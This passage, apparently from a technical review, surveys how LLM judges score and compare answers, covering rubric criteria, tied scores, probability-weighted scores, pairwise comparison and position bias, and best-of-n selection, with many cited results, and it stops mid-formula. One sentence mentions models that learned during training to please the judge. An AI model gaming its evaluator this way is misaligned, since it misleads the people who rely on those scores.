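*Rubrics on Trial* has a test that could catch some bad additions to a rubric. In the prime number example, a proposed criterion requires two separate reasoning steps. It ranks the two original answers correctly, since only the justified one meets it. The test then takes another answer, which properly justifies its choice in one step, and splits that justification into two. A comparison finds the two versions equally good, so the method rejects the criterion. The justified original answer was better because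 it gave a justification, regardless of the number of steps.

Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which rubrics generated without such checks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. On hard pairs in another benchmark, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. Adding detail to a rubric therefore helps only if the new criteria measure what makes an answer better.

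### Judges can agree without separating answers

Developers often justify a detailed rubric by showing that it makes judges agree. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, studied such agreement with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations then graded all the answers. With the published marking guidance, their scores were almost interchangeable, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores.

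Most of that agreement came from the official answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer where there was one. Agreement (ICC) barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. When he removed the official answers too, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Scores for answers to a mathematics question that the judges could solve themselves stayed as far apart as before, but on questions that the judges could only check against the official answer, the gaps shrank to about a third of their previous size.

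The six questions with no published rubric show that judges can agree without separating the answers. The judges' scores for the same answer were about as close together as on questions with detailed rubrics, but the spread between answers was only about a fifth as wide. The ICC was low, at 0.466, because every answer got much the same mark.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on both how consistent the judges are and how much the answers differ, because it is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. Suppose judges' scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the standard deviation between answers is 0.22, the ICC is 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If it is only 0.043, the ICC drops to 0.43, even though the judges are just as consistent.

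A high ICC doesn't rule out frequent ties either. The highest in the study, 0.983, was for questions with a single criterion and only two possible scores. The judges agreed almost perfectly on which answers passed but couldn't rank the ones that did.

Essays, which have no single correct answer, received nearly equal scores under every form of guidance. Even with a rubric of up to 26 levels, the average scores for the six writers' essays differed by at most 4% of full marks. Lin had no human grades for the essays, so they may really have been that similar in quality, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose.

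## Whether the judge has a preference its score does not show

When a judge gives two answers the same score, it may still slightly favour one of them. Researchers have looked for this preference in the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores, and in its verdict when it reads both answers together. The important measure in both cases is how often the preference agrees with the label.

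### Breaking ties with probabilities

A probability-weighted score multiplies each score on the scale by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a critic gives the first answer about the Moon a 3 with probability 0.15, a 4 with 0.70 and a 5 with 0.15, and gives the fuller answer the same scores with probabilities 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The critic prints a 4 for both. The weighted score is 4.0 for the first answer and 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.3 for the fuller one, so the fuller answer ranks higher.

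Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether such differences usually favour the better answer. They had GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score answers from 1 to 9. The pairs came from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 manually checked pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and from MT-Bench, where they used the 1,132 pairs on which the human raters unanimously preferred one answer. The table shows how often both answers in a pair had the same most likely score, and how often the weighted score picked the preferred answer in those ties. The judges gave their scores without reasoning first.

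| Judge | Dataset | Pairs tied | Tied pairs the weighted score got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 21% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 35% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 45% | 71% |

Both judges therefore had some preference in many of the pairs they tied, and it was right more often than a guess.

Weighted scores raised GPT-4o's half-credit accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs whose most likely scores were tied. For GPT-4o, these were 17% of the pairs, and the weighted score beat a coin toss on them by 22 percentage points, which adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points. On pairs that the most likely score had already separated, the two methods were about equally accurate. A developer who switches to weighted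 scores should therefore expect them to help mainly with breaking ties.

A longer scale did not make the weighted scores more accurate. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the nine scores with 99, accuracy stayed at 79.3% for Llama and dropped from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o. Llama's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. They gained about half a point for both judges on RewardBench by lowering each answer's score according to how much probability lay below the mean. This penalizes answers that the judge gives a larger chance of a low score.

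### Reasoning first can hide a preference

Developers often tell a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score. In the same study, a brief explanation made the score probabilities much more concentrated. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities averaged about 0.8 of a point on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Llama's fell from 0.8 to 0.5. This is probably because the explanation follows one line of argument, and the probabilities then reflect the score that follows from that argument and not the model's initial uncertainty.

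Reasoning settled some ties, lowering GPT-4o's tie rate from 17% to 13% and Llama's from 35% to 27%. But on the remaining ties, the weighted score was right only 64% of the time for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama, compared with 72% and 69% without reasoning. Overall, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Llama's weighted scores from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

The result comes from 2024 models writing short explanations from one prompt, so it may not hold for newer models that reason at length. Landesberg's judge also did worse when it thought step by step before scoring. It picked the best of several answers for 35% of 300 prompts, down from 39%, a difference of only about 12 prompts.

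### Yes-probabilities and probes

Girrbach and colleagues tried weighted scores and two other ways to get a finer score from a judge. In one, they asked the judge whether an answer was good, allowed only "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the other, they used a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They trained the probe to tell better answers from worse ones using the judge's activations just before it wrote its score.

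The table gives average accuracy on the ten pairwise datasets, with ties between printed scores broken at random. The probes in the table were trained on preference pairs from the Tülu mixture.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 (%) | Weighted score (%) | Yes-probability (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Llama 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
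| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

Weighted scores helped three of the five judges by 4 to 6 points. They also helped rank many answers to one prompt. When 22 models answered the same 1,000 prompts, the correlation between Llama 70B's ranking and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.30 with printed scores to 0.45 with weighted ones.

Part of the gain may come from omitting written feedback rather than from revealing hidden preferences. The judges wrote feedback before their printed scores but wrote none under the other methods, and Wang, Zhang and Choi's results suggest that leaving out the explanation can improve accuracy.

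The gain on ordinary preference data was also smaller. On 10,000 Tülu pairs, weighted scores raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points for Selene, Llama and Phi-4. In the audit, these judges had tied between 27% and 40% of the Tülu pairs on the 1–10 scale. If the whole gain came from ties, the weighted scores were right on only about 57% of them. This estimate is rough because the published accuracies are rounded to whole points, but it is well below the 69–72% on RewardBench.

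Yes-probabilities were less consistent. They raised Phi-4's accuracy on RewardBench-2 from 73% to 86%. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, they lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 76% to 59% and Selene's from 74% to 47%. Most yes-probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they are better suited to catching bad answers than to ranking good ones.

The two failures with weighted scores look like formatting problems. Prometheus didn't follow prompts that asked for a bare number or a "yes" or "no", so it produced almost no usable scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi avoided this by writing the start of the reply for it, so that the next token had to be a score. With that change, Prometheus reached 75.2% on RewardBench with weighted scores and 66.0% with its most likely scores, so it did have preferences that its most likely scores didn't show.

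For Qwen3, Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated probabilities. A more specific cause may be that Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a 10 begins with the same token as a 1. A formula that uses only the next token would then give some of the best answers the lowest score. That would fit the negative correlation (−0.15) between Qwen3's weighted scores and GPT-5-mini's ranking in the ranking test.

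Probes worked for all three judges that Girrbach and colleagues tried, including the two whose weighted scores failed. However, a probe learns from labels, so it may find a difference between two answers that does not affect the judge's assessment. On JudgeBench, Qwen3's accuracy was 61% with printed scores, 69% with yes-probabilities and 90% with a probe. On UltraFeedback, the same probe lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%. These large changes in both directions suggest that the probe had learned a standard different from the judge's. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without preference labels, by treating answers from stronger models as good and answers from weaker ones as bad. These probes did about as well on average, but they also learn a standard from outside the judge.

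### What a developer can get access to

Weighted scores and yes-probabilities require the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial services don't supply. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) leaves Claude 3 Haiku out of its test of weighted scores for this reason. Probes require the model's activations, so in practice a developer has to run an open model.

Asking for the score several times and averaging the results needs no special access. Landesberg did this with five scores per answer on 500 prompts. Averaging cut the share of prompts where two or more of the four answers tied for the top score from 99% to 29%, but the share where the judge picked the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Asking again only about the two leading answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

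### Asking the judge to compare the answers

A judge can compare two answers directly through any interface. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs, after the same version of the model had scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
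| Right when it chose a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Half-credit accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The set includes 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. If both methods got all of these right, half-credit accuracy on the other 6,500 pairs was about 57% for separate scores and 79% for comparison, so the easy pairs don't explain the improvement.

The most direct evidence about ties comes from 3,662 pairs in which GPT-5 had given both answers the same score but the reference labels favoured one. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the labels differed least to 94.1% where they differed most. Some of the equal scores therefore hid large differences in quality that GPT-5 could easily identify.

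This doesn't prove that GPT-5 already preferred the better answer when it scored them separately. Reading the two together can reveal an omission that isn't apparent from either answer alone, as in the test with restricted answers described earlier. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who only wants to pick the better answer, but a preference that forms during the comparison can't be recovered from the original scores.

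In *TrustJudge*, Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a 1–5 scale conflicted with its own comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. Equal scores counted as a conflict if the comparison had a winner. Weighted scores on a longer scale reduced the rate to 14.9%. Part of this drop could occur even without a hidden preference, because breaking ties at random would also remove half of the conflicts that come from equal scores.

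A judge's confidence in its comparison is a poor guide to the strength of its preference. Landesberg found that in 490 pairs, most token probabilities for "A" and "B" were above 0.8 or below 0.2. When the probability of "A" was in the top range, averaging 98%, A was the better answer only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability worked better at the extremes, where it stated 88% on average and was right 76% of the time. It was unreliable in the middle, where A won only 46% of the time when the judge put its chances at about 69%.

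### Preferences for a position

Comparison can also produce a winner when the judge has no preference between the answers, because the judge may favor whichever answer is in a particular slot. To separate this slot bias from real preference, Gondara and colleagues had each of their three judges compare 500 pairs in both orders. They scored each verdict from +2, if the answer in the first slot was much better, to −2, if the answer in the second was much better. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the judge's preference between them but leaves the slot bias unchanged. If q is the preference for the answer that starts in the first slot and b is the slot bias, the two verdicts are q + b and −q + b. Half their sum is b, and half their difference is q.

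For example, a judge that gives +1 in both orders has a q of 0 and a b of 1. It has called each answer slightly better than the other, depending only on which came first.

The average bias was −0.33 (towards the second slot) for both DeepSeek and Qwen, and +0.89 (towards the first) for Nemotron, so one fixed adjustment can't correct slot bias for all judges. Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a useful preference. The correlation between q and the difference in GPT-4's scores was 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen, but 0.10 for Nemotron.

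Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament in which each judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, always with the answer listed earlier in the first slot. This left a tie for first place in only 4–10% of prompts, compared with 40–47% for scores from 0 to 100. But the winner matched GPT-4's top answer less often than with those scores:

| Judge | Scores from 0 to 100 | Tournament |
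|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% |
| Nemotron | 54% | 38% |

Choosing at random would have matched 36% of the time, so Nemotron's tournament was little better than guessing. In prompts with four answers, Nemotron chose the one listed first 67.5% of the time, while DeepSeek chose the last one 44.6% of the time. A more balanced schedule of comparisons would have reduced this problem, so the tournament mainly shows the danger of an unbalanced schedule and is weaker evidence about the limits of careful comparisons.

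Comparing each pair in both orders and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties hides preferences too, Wang, Zhang and Choi found. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare the RewardBench pairs in both orders, with a tie as a third option. Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined its two printed verdicts, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. Both methods pick the same winner whenever the verdicts agree, so the improvement came from pairs where the order changed the verdict. For instance, Llama might favour whichever response came first, but more strongly when that was the better one.

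### Preferences for the wrong qualities

Balancing the order of the answers doesn't help if comparing them draws the judge's attention to the wrong qualities. Jeong and colleagues tested this by running both probability-weighted scoring and direct comparison on 319 misleading pairs from LLMBar and 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. In each misleading pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but doesn't follow it.

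| Judge | Misleading pairs, weighted scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, weighted scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Every judge did better with comparison on the ordinary pairs and worse on the misleading ones. On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing, so comparison had given it a preference for the wrong answer. GPT-4o's loss was much smaller, about six of the 319 pairs.

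In one of the misleading pairs, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine uses of AI in several fields. GPT-3.5 chose the list for its breadth, although the user had asked for a single example.

Jeong and colleagues read judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the worse answer the judge had chosen. They therefore had the judge write a separate assessment of each answer before comparing them. This raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

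Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) also compared the two methods in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which Girrbach and colleagues cite as evidence that separate numerical scores are harder to distort with irrelevant features. The choice between methods therefore depends partly on where the answers come from. Comparison suits two ordinary answers from similar models, but answers from a model that learned during training to please the judge may be more like the misleading pairs.

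The judge's ability also affects which method works best. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, GPT-4o's best results on RewardBench were 90.5% when it compared the answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The three smaller models all did best with separate scores, as long as the scores were calculated from the probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 79.3% with weighted scores, 76.8% when it read both answers and scored each, and 74.2% when it only picked a winner.

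### Comparison on a budget

With more than two answers, the benefit of comparison also has to be weighed against the extra computation it requires. Landesberg tested this on prompts with four answers each. He measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved.

| Judge | Prompts | Four separate scores | All six comparisons | Four of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
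| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparison did worse than separate scoring with both judges, even when it used more than twice as many tokens. The last column is meant to match the token budget of separate scoring. But based on the tokens used by the full set of comparisons, four comparisons would still use about 60% more tokens than four scores with GPT-4.1-mini and nearly 40% more with GPT-5, so if anything the test favored comparison.

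The samples are small, and the 40 prompts behind the GPT-5 result may not be typical, because separate scores achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement on them but only 21.0% in Landesberg's main benchmark. Comparison did better in a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, at 51.3% against 20.7% for separate scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A method that breaks ties well in single pairs may therefore not be the best way to choose among four answers, but these results don't establish which method usually is.

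### When a tie is the right answer

Comparison removes some ties that were correct. GPT-5 gave both answers equal scores in about 4,186 of Landesberg's 7,000 pairs. The labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of these and were tied in the other 524 or so. When GPT-5 compared the answers, it declared only about 273 ties in total, and about 77 of those were in the 3,662 pairs where the labels had a winner. That leaves at most 196 ties for the pairs where the labels were also tied, so GPT-5 must have picked a winner in at least 328 of those pairs, or 63%.

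The prompt encouraged this by discouraging ties, and a different prompt might have kept more of them. A system that has to show a user one of two equally good answers can pick either without harm, but in a preference dataset each of these verdicts would become a label that trains a model on a difference the reference doesn't support.

Human raters often fail to agree on a winner too. MT-Bench has 1,814 pairs of answers with human judgments, and the raters unanimously preferred one answer in only 1,132 of them. In the other 38%, they disagreed or at least one called a tie. The benchmark results for hidden preferences leave these pairs out, so they cover the pairs that should be easiest to judge.

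The judge's score probabilities weakly indicate which pairs people disagree on. On the MT-Bench pairs with several human judgments, the spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities had a correlation of about 0.2 with how much people disagreed. That correlation is too weak to identify individual ties reliably.

A developer who uses weighted scores can restore some ties by treating any difference below a chosen tolerance as a tie. With a tolerance of 0.1, scores of 4.02 and 4.05 would tie, while the invented scores of 4.0 and 4.3 for the Moon answers would not. *TrustJudge* recommends a small positive tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the judge, so a developer should set it using labelled pairs that include ties.

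### How much of a tie is hidden preference

Accuracy on tied pairs gives a rough estimate of how often a judge has a useful preference. Suppose its preference is correct in some of these pairs and random in the rest. It then picks the better answer in all of the first group and half of the second, so the first group's share of tied pairs is twice the accuracy minus one. That share is zero at 50% accuracy and one half at 75%.

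| Judge | Pairs | Method | Right on tied pairs | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chatbot Arena | Comparison | 78.5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | Weighted scores | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | Weighted scores | 62% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | Weighted scores | 69% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | Weighted scores | 71% | 42% |

These estimates count only preferences that agree with the labels. Firmly preferring the wrong answer lowers a judge's estimate, so the share of ties in which the judge has any preference could be higher. The methods and datasets also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the judges.

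GPT-5's ties between separate scores fall into three groups. In about 13% of them, the labels were tied as well. In about half, the labels had a winner and GPT-5 preferred it; these make up 57% of the ties where the labels had a winner. In the remaining 37% or so, the labels had a winner but GPT-5 had no useful preference. A strong judge on a long scale can thus have a preference that its scores do not show in about half of its ties.

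Small open judges that follow the scoring format also have some preferences their scores don't show, and using probabilities to recover them is safer than using comparison. On the Tülu pairs, however, the estimated 57% accuracy means that even the larger open judges could identify the better answer in only about 14% of their ties. In most of their ties, either the answers are of similar quality or the judge can't distinguish the better one.

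Nemotron is the clearest case of a judge whose comparisons reveal little that its scores miss. Even after Gondara and colleagues removed its slot bias, its preferences had almost no relation to GPT-4's scores. The scores it gave responses separately were more useful, so a developer who replaced them with single comparisons would get fewer ties but worse choices.

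## What ties cost when a critic picks the best answer

When several answers share the top score, a best-of-n system picks one of them at random. The cost depends on which answers tie.

With Landesberg's four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a four-way tie lowers the average pick from 0.90 to about 0.74. Landesberg rates a judge by its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that it captures:

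recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick),

with each quality averaged over all prompts. Landesberg works out only the four-way tie, but the other rows below follow from the same formula.

| Answers that share the top score | Average quality of the pick | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.90 scores highest) | 0.90 | 100% |
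| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.80 | 37% |
| All four | 0.74 | 0% |
| 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 | 0.69 | −33% |

A tie among the three worst answers doesn't change which answer the critic picks if the best one scores higher. The pair tie rate counts all ties equally, so it doesn't measure how much quality a system loses.

### Five thousand choices

Landesberg's main benchmark uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models and vote on their answers. Each prompt has four candidate answers, all from Meta's Llama models. Two come from a 70-billion-parameter model given the same instructions both times, the third from that model given different instructions, and the fourth from a 405-billion-parameter model.

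The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. According to Landesberg, teams often assume a judge with that correlation is safe to use, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, while random choice would pick it for 25% if every prompt had a single best answer. The judge gave tied scores to 66.5% of pairs, while only 16.1% were tied in the reference labels.

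In another of Landesberg's tests, a perfect selector replaced the judge on some of the prompts. From the results, we estimate that the average label was about 0.76 for a random pick, 0.78 for the judge's pick and 0.85 for the best answer. The judge therefore gained about 0.02 over a random pick, out of a possible 0.09.

### Why the overall correlation looks better

Suppose a judge gives a 90 to every answer to an easy question and a 60 to every answer to a hard one. The easy question's answers have true qualities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the hard question's have 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Across all eight answers, the scores correlate with quality at 0.94, because the easy question has both the higher scores and the better answers. But the judge ties all four answers to each question, so its recovery is zero.

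Landesberg removes this effect by correlating only the deviations from each prompt's average, in scores and in labels. This within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

We can work out how much it contributed to the overall figure. With 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels lying between prompts, the overall correlation splits into

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within.

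With r_within at 0.27, the second term is about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers. A judge that agreed equally well about prompts but could not tell which answer was better would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that also matched the labels perfectly within each prompt would reach only 0.63. Landesberg also proves that any overall correlation strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

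If quality and scores followed bell curves and never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation. That would predict 27% here, 6 points above the actual figure. Landesberg attributes the gap to ties and other departures from these assumptions. Ties could lower recovery by more than this gap, because rounding close answers to the same score usually lowers the within-prompt correlation too.

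### Where the scores and labels came from

Landesberg took the labels from an earlier project without explaining how they were produced. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes that project, which used 5,000 Arena prompts and the same Llama configurations. The labels were GPT-5's scores for every answer. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with GPT-5, even though its prompts come from a site known for human votes.

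The judge in that project was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reports the same judge and source of labels for a public sample of the data. But in a later paper, Landesberg identifies the judge as GPT-5 at temperature 0. Landesberg and Narayan report that this setting was unavailable for GPT-5 when they ran their experiments.

The results also fit GPT-4.1-nano better than GPT-5 as the judge. If GPT-5 had produced both the scores and the labels, we would expect a correlation well above 0.47. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-nano's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's labels at 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as in the main benchmark. The 21% recovery therefore probably comes from using a small, cheap judge, which would help explain why GPT-5 reached 79.8% in Landesberg's 40-prompt pilot.

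This also weakens the evidence from re-judging tied pairs side by side. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the tied scores, GPT-5 was breaking another model's ties, and its choices were checked against labels that GPT-5 had also produced. The 78.5% accuracy would then show little about whether a judge has a preference between responses it scored equally.

The labels are also partly random. GPT-5 scored each answer once at temperature 1.0, so another run could have given a different score. Even if four answers were equally good, one would often get the highest label by luck, and the formula would count picking it as a possible improvement. No judge could reliably predict that luck, so 100% recovery is probably impossible on this benchmark.

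### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg also tested five named judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Right when scores differ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
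| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate when they gave two answers different scores, but Claude tied more than twice as many pairs. If each tie counts as half correct, GPT-5.2's accuracy would be about 70% and Claude's about 61%. Ties therefore probably explain much of the 22-point difference in their recovery. They don't explain Gemini's low recovery, since it tied slightly fewer pairs than Claude and was wrong more often on the rest.

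GPT-5.2 may also have an advantage because its predecessor, GPT-5, produced the labels, and the two may rate responses in similar ways that other judges don't share. Being an OpenAI model isn't enough for a high score, though, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse than Claude. The tie rates don't depend on the labels, so this advantage can't explain GPT-5.2's lower rate.

The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. Landesberg estimated the main judge's recovery from about 500 labelled prompts, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That margin is larger than the gap between Gemini and Llama, or between Claude and GPT-4.1-mini.

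Recovery can also be low when the labels don't depend on another model's judgment. Landesberg found a recovery of 30% on 512 mathematics prompts, each with 32 solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect. The overall and within-prompt correlations were closer together, at 0.38 and 0.30, because most of the variation in correctness was between solutions to the same problem.

### Recovery depends on the candidates

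Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, because that corresponded to roughly 50% recovery in the main benchmark. The relationship differed on other data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a correlation of 0.63 corresponded to 86.7% recovery. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, with two answers each, a correlation of 0.62 corresponded to only 49.5%. A developer with labelled candidates should therefore measure recovery directly.

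Candidates that all come from one model may be especially hard to separate. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's, but it tied 69.4% of pairs and its recovery was only 2.2%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but many best-of-n systems also draw all their candidates from one model.

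More candidates also give the judge more chances to miss the best one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether judges can pick a research agent's verified run from a group that also contains four to seven flawed versions. Judges did worse at this than at scoring the verified run above one flawed version. The test counts a tie for the top score as a failure, while random tie-breaking would sometimes pick the right run. Part of the drop comes from the number of rivals alone. A judge with an independent 90% chance of ranking the right run above each of five rivals would rank it above all five only 59% of the time.

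Picking the best answer can improve results a lot when models solve a task on some attempts and fail on others. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, where AI agents complete tasks on a command line. A perfect selector choosing among runs from the whole leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks, but a standard judge gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons.

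Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score two runs in the same prompt and measured how often it scored the successful run higher than the failed one. Using the probabilities of up to 20 possible scores instead of a single score raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for each alone. Even with these finer scores, the judge failed to score the successful run higher in more than a fifth of pairs, so many of its mistakes were not caused by ties.

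### Recalibration leaves the choice unchanged

Developers often recalibrate a judge by adjusting its scores to match reference labels on average. Landesberg did this for all five judges with isotonic regression, which can stretch or squeeze the scale but never reverses the order of two scores. The overall correlation rose by an average of 23%, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

An adjustment that keeps the order of the scores can't break ties, and it can create new ones. Isotonic regression, for example, sometimes gives neighbouring scores the same value.

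Landesberg also tried a version that took each answer's length into account, which can separate answers with the same score. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, but accuracy on pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg attributes this to length breaking ties without tracking quality. But the system already breaks ties at random, so breaking them without regard to quality would leave recovery unchanged on average. Length probably helped slightly in choosing the best answer. Accuracy may have fallen partly because it now included difficult pairs that the judge had previously tied.

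### Bad candidates make any judge look good

The dataset has a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model wrote to be unhelpful. Landesberg left it out of the main results, then added it to see how the measures changed.

| Candidates | Overall correlation | Right when scores differ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With the unhelpful answer added | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

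The judge was no better at choosing among the four useful answers. It simply also had to compare each of them with the unhelpful answer, which was easy, and it got 98.2% of those pairs right when it scored the two answers differently. Only four of the ten possible pairs include the unhelpful answer, but the judge tied most of the other six. If it rarely tied the easy pairs, they made up about two-thirds of the pairs that count towards accuracy.

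Recovery rose because random choice became a weaker baseline. By our rough estimate, the average quality of a random pick fell from 0.76 to 0.64, while the judge's picks and the best answers scored about the same as before. A judge that avoided the unhelpful answer and otherwise chose at random would have a recovery of nearly 60%.

### When the scores do differ

Sood reads much the same data more favourably. In the public sample, GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of answers exactly 0.85 out of 1. Sood formed 111,400 pairs from 480 labelled answers and found that, when the scores differed, the higher-scored answer had the better label 73.6% of the time. This rose to 82.0% when the labels were more than 0.3 apart. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality.

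Sood adds that when the scores are equal, the labels split almost evenly, with the first answer labeled better 52.5% of the time. We'd expect this from any judge, because if the scores don't determine which answer is listed first, the first one will have the better label in about half of the pairs.

Most of the 111,400 pairs contain answers to different prompts, so they don't test the choice a best-of-n system makes. Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge gave tied scores to 46.9% of these pairs and was right on 84.6% of the rest, but the results depended heavily on the second answer.

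| Standard answer compared with | Pairs | Tied | Right when scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another from the same model and instructions | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 |
| One written with different instructions | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
| A deliberately unhelpful one | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 |

Without the unhelpful answers, the judge gave different scores to the two answers in only eight of 29 pairs, and it got four of those eight right. Eight pairs are too few to tell whether its score differences help choose between similar answers, and the 84.6% doesn't show that they do.

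Sood aims to estimate how often one system beats another over many prompts. Over that many prompts, occasional errors and random tie-breaks can average out, so a judge that often gives tied scores may still identify the better system. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, GPT-4.1-nano's uncalibrated scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 90.9% of the time, although four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system. Averaging doesn't help in the same way when a best-of-n system chooses one response per prompt, because a user who receives a bad response doesn't benefit from good choices on other prompts.

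### Two versions of Kendall's tau

Measuring agreement within each prompt avoids the problem with the overall correlation, but some within-prompt measures still hide ties. A common one is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of answers to a prompt. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. The two main versions are

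tau-a = (C − D) / n₀

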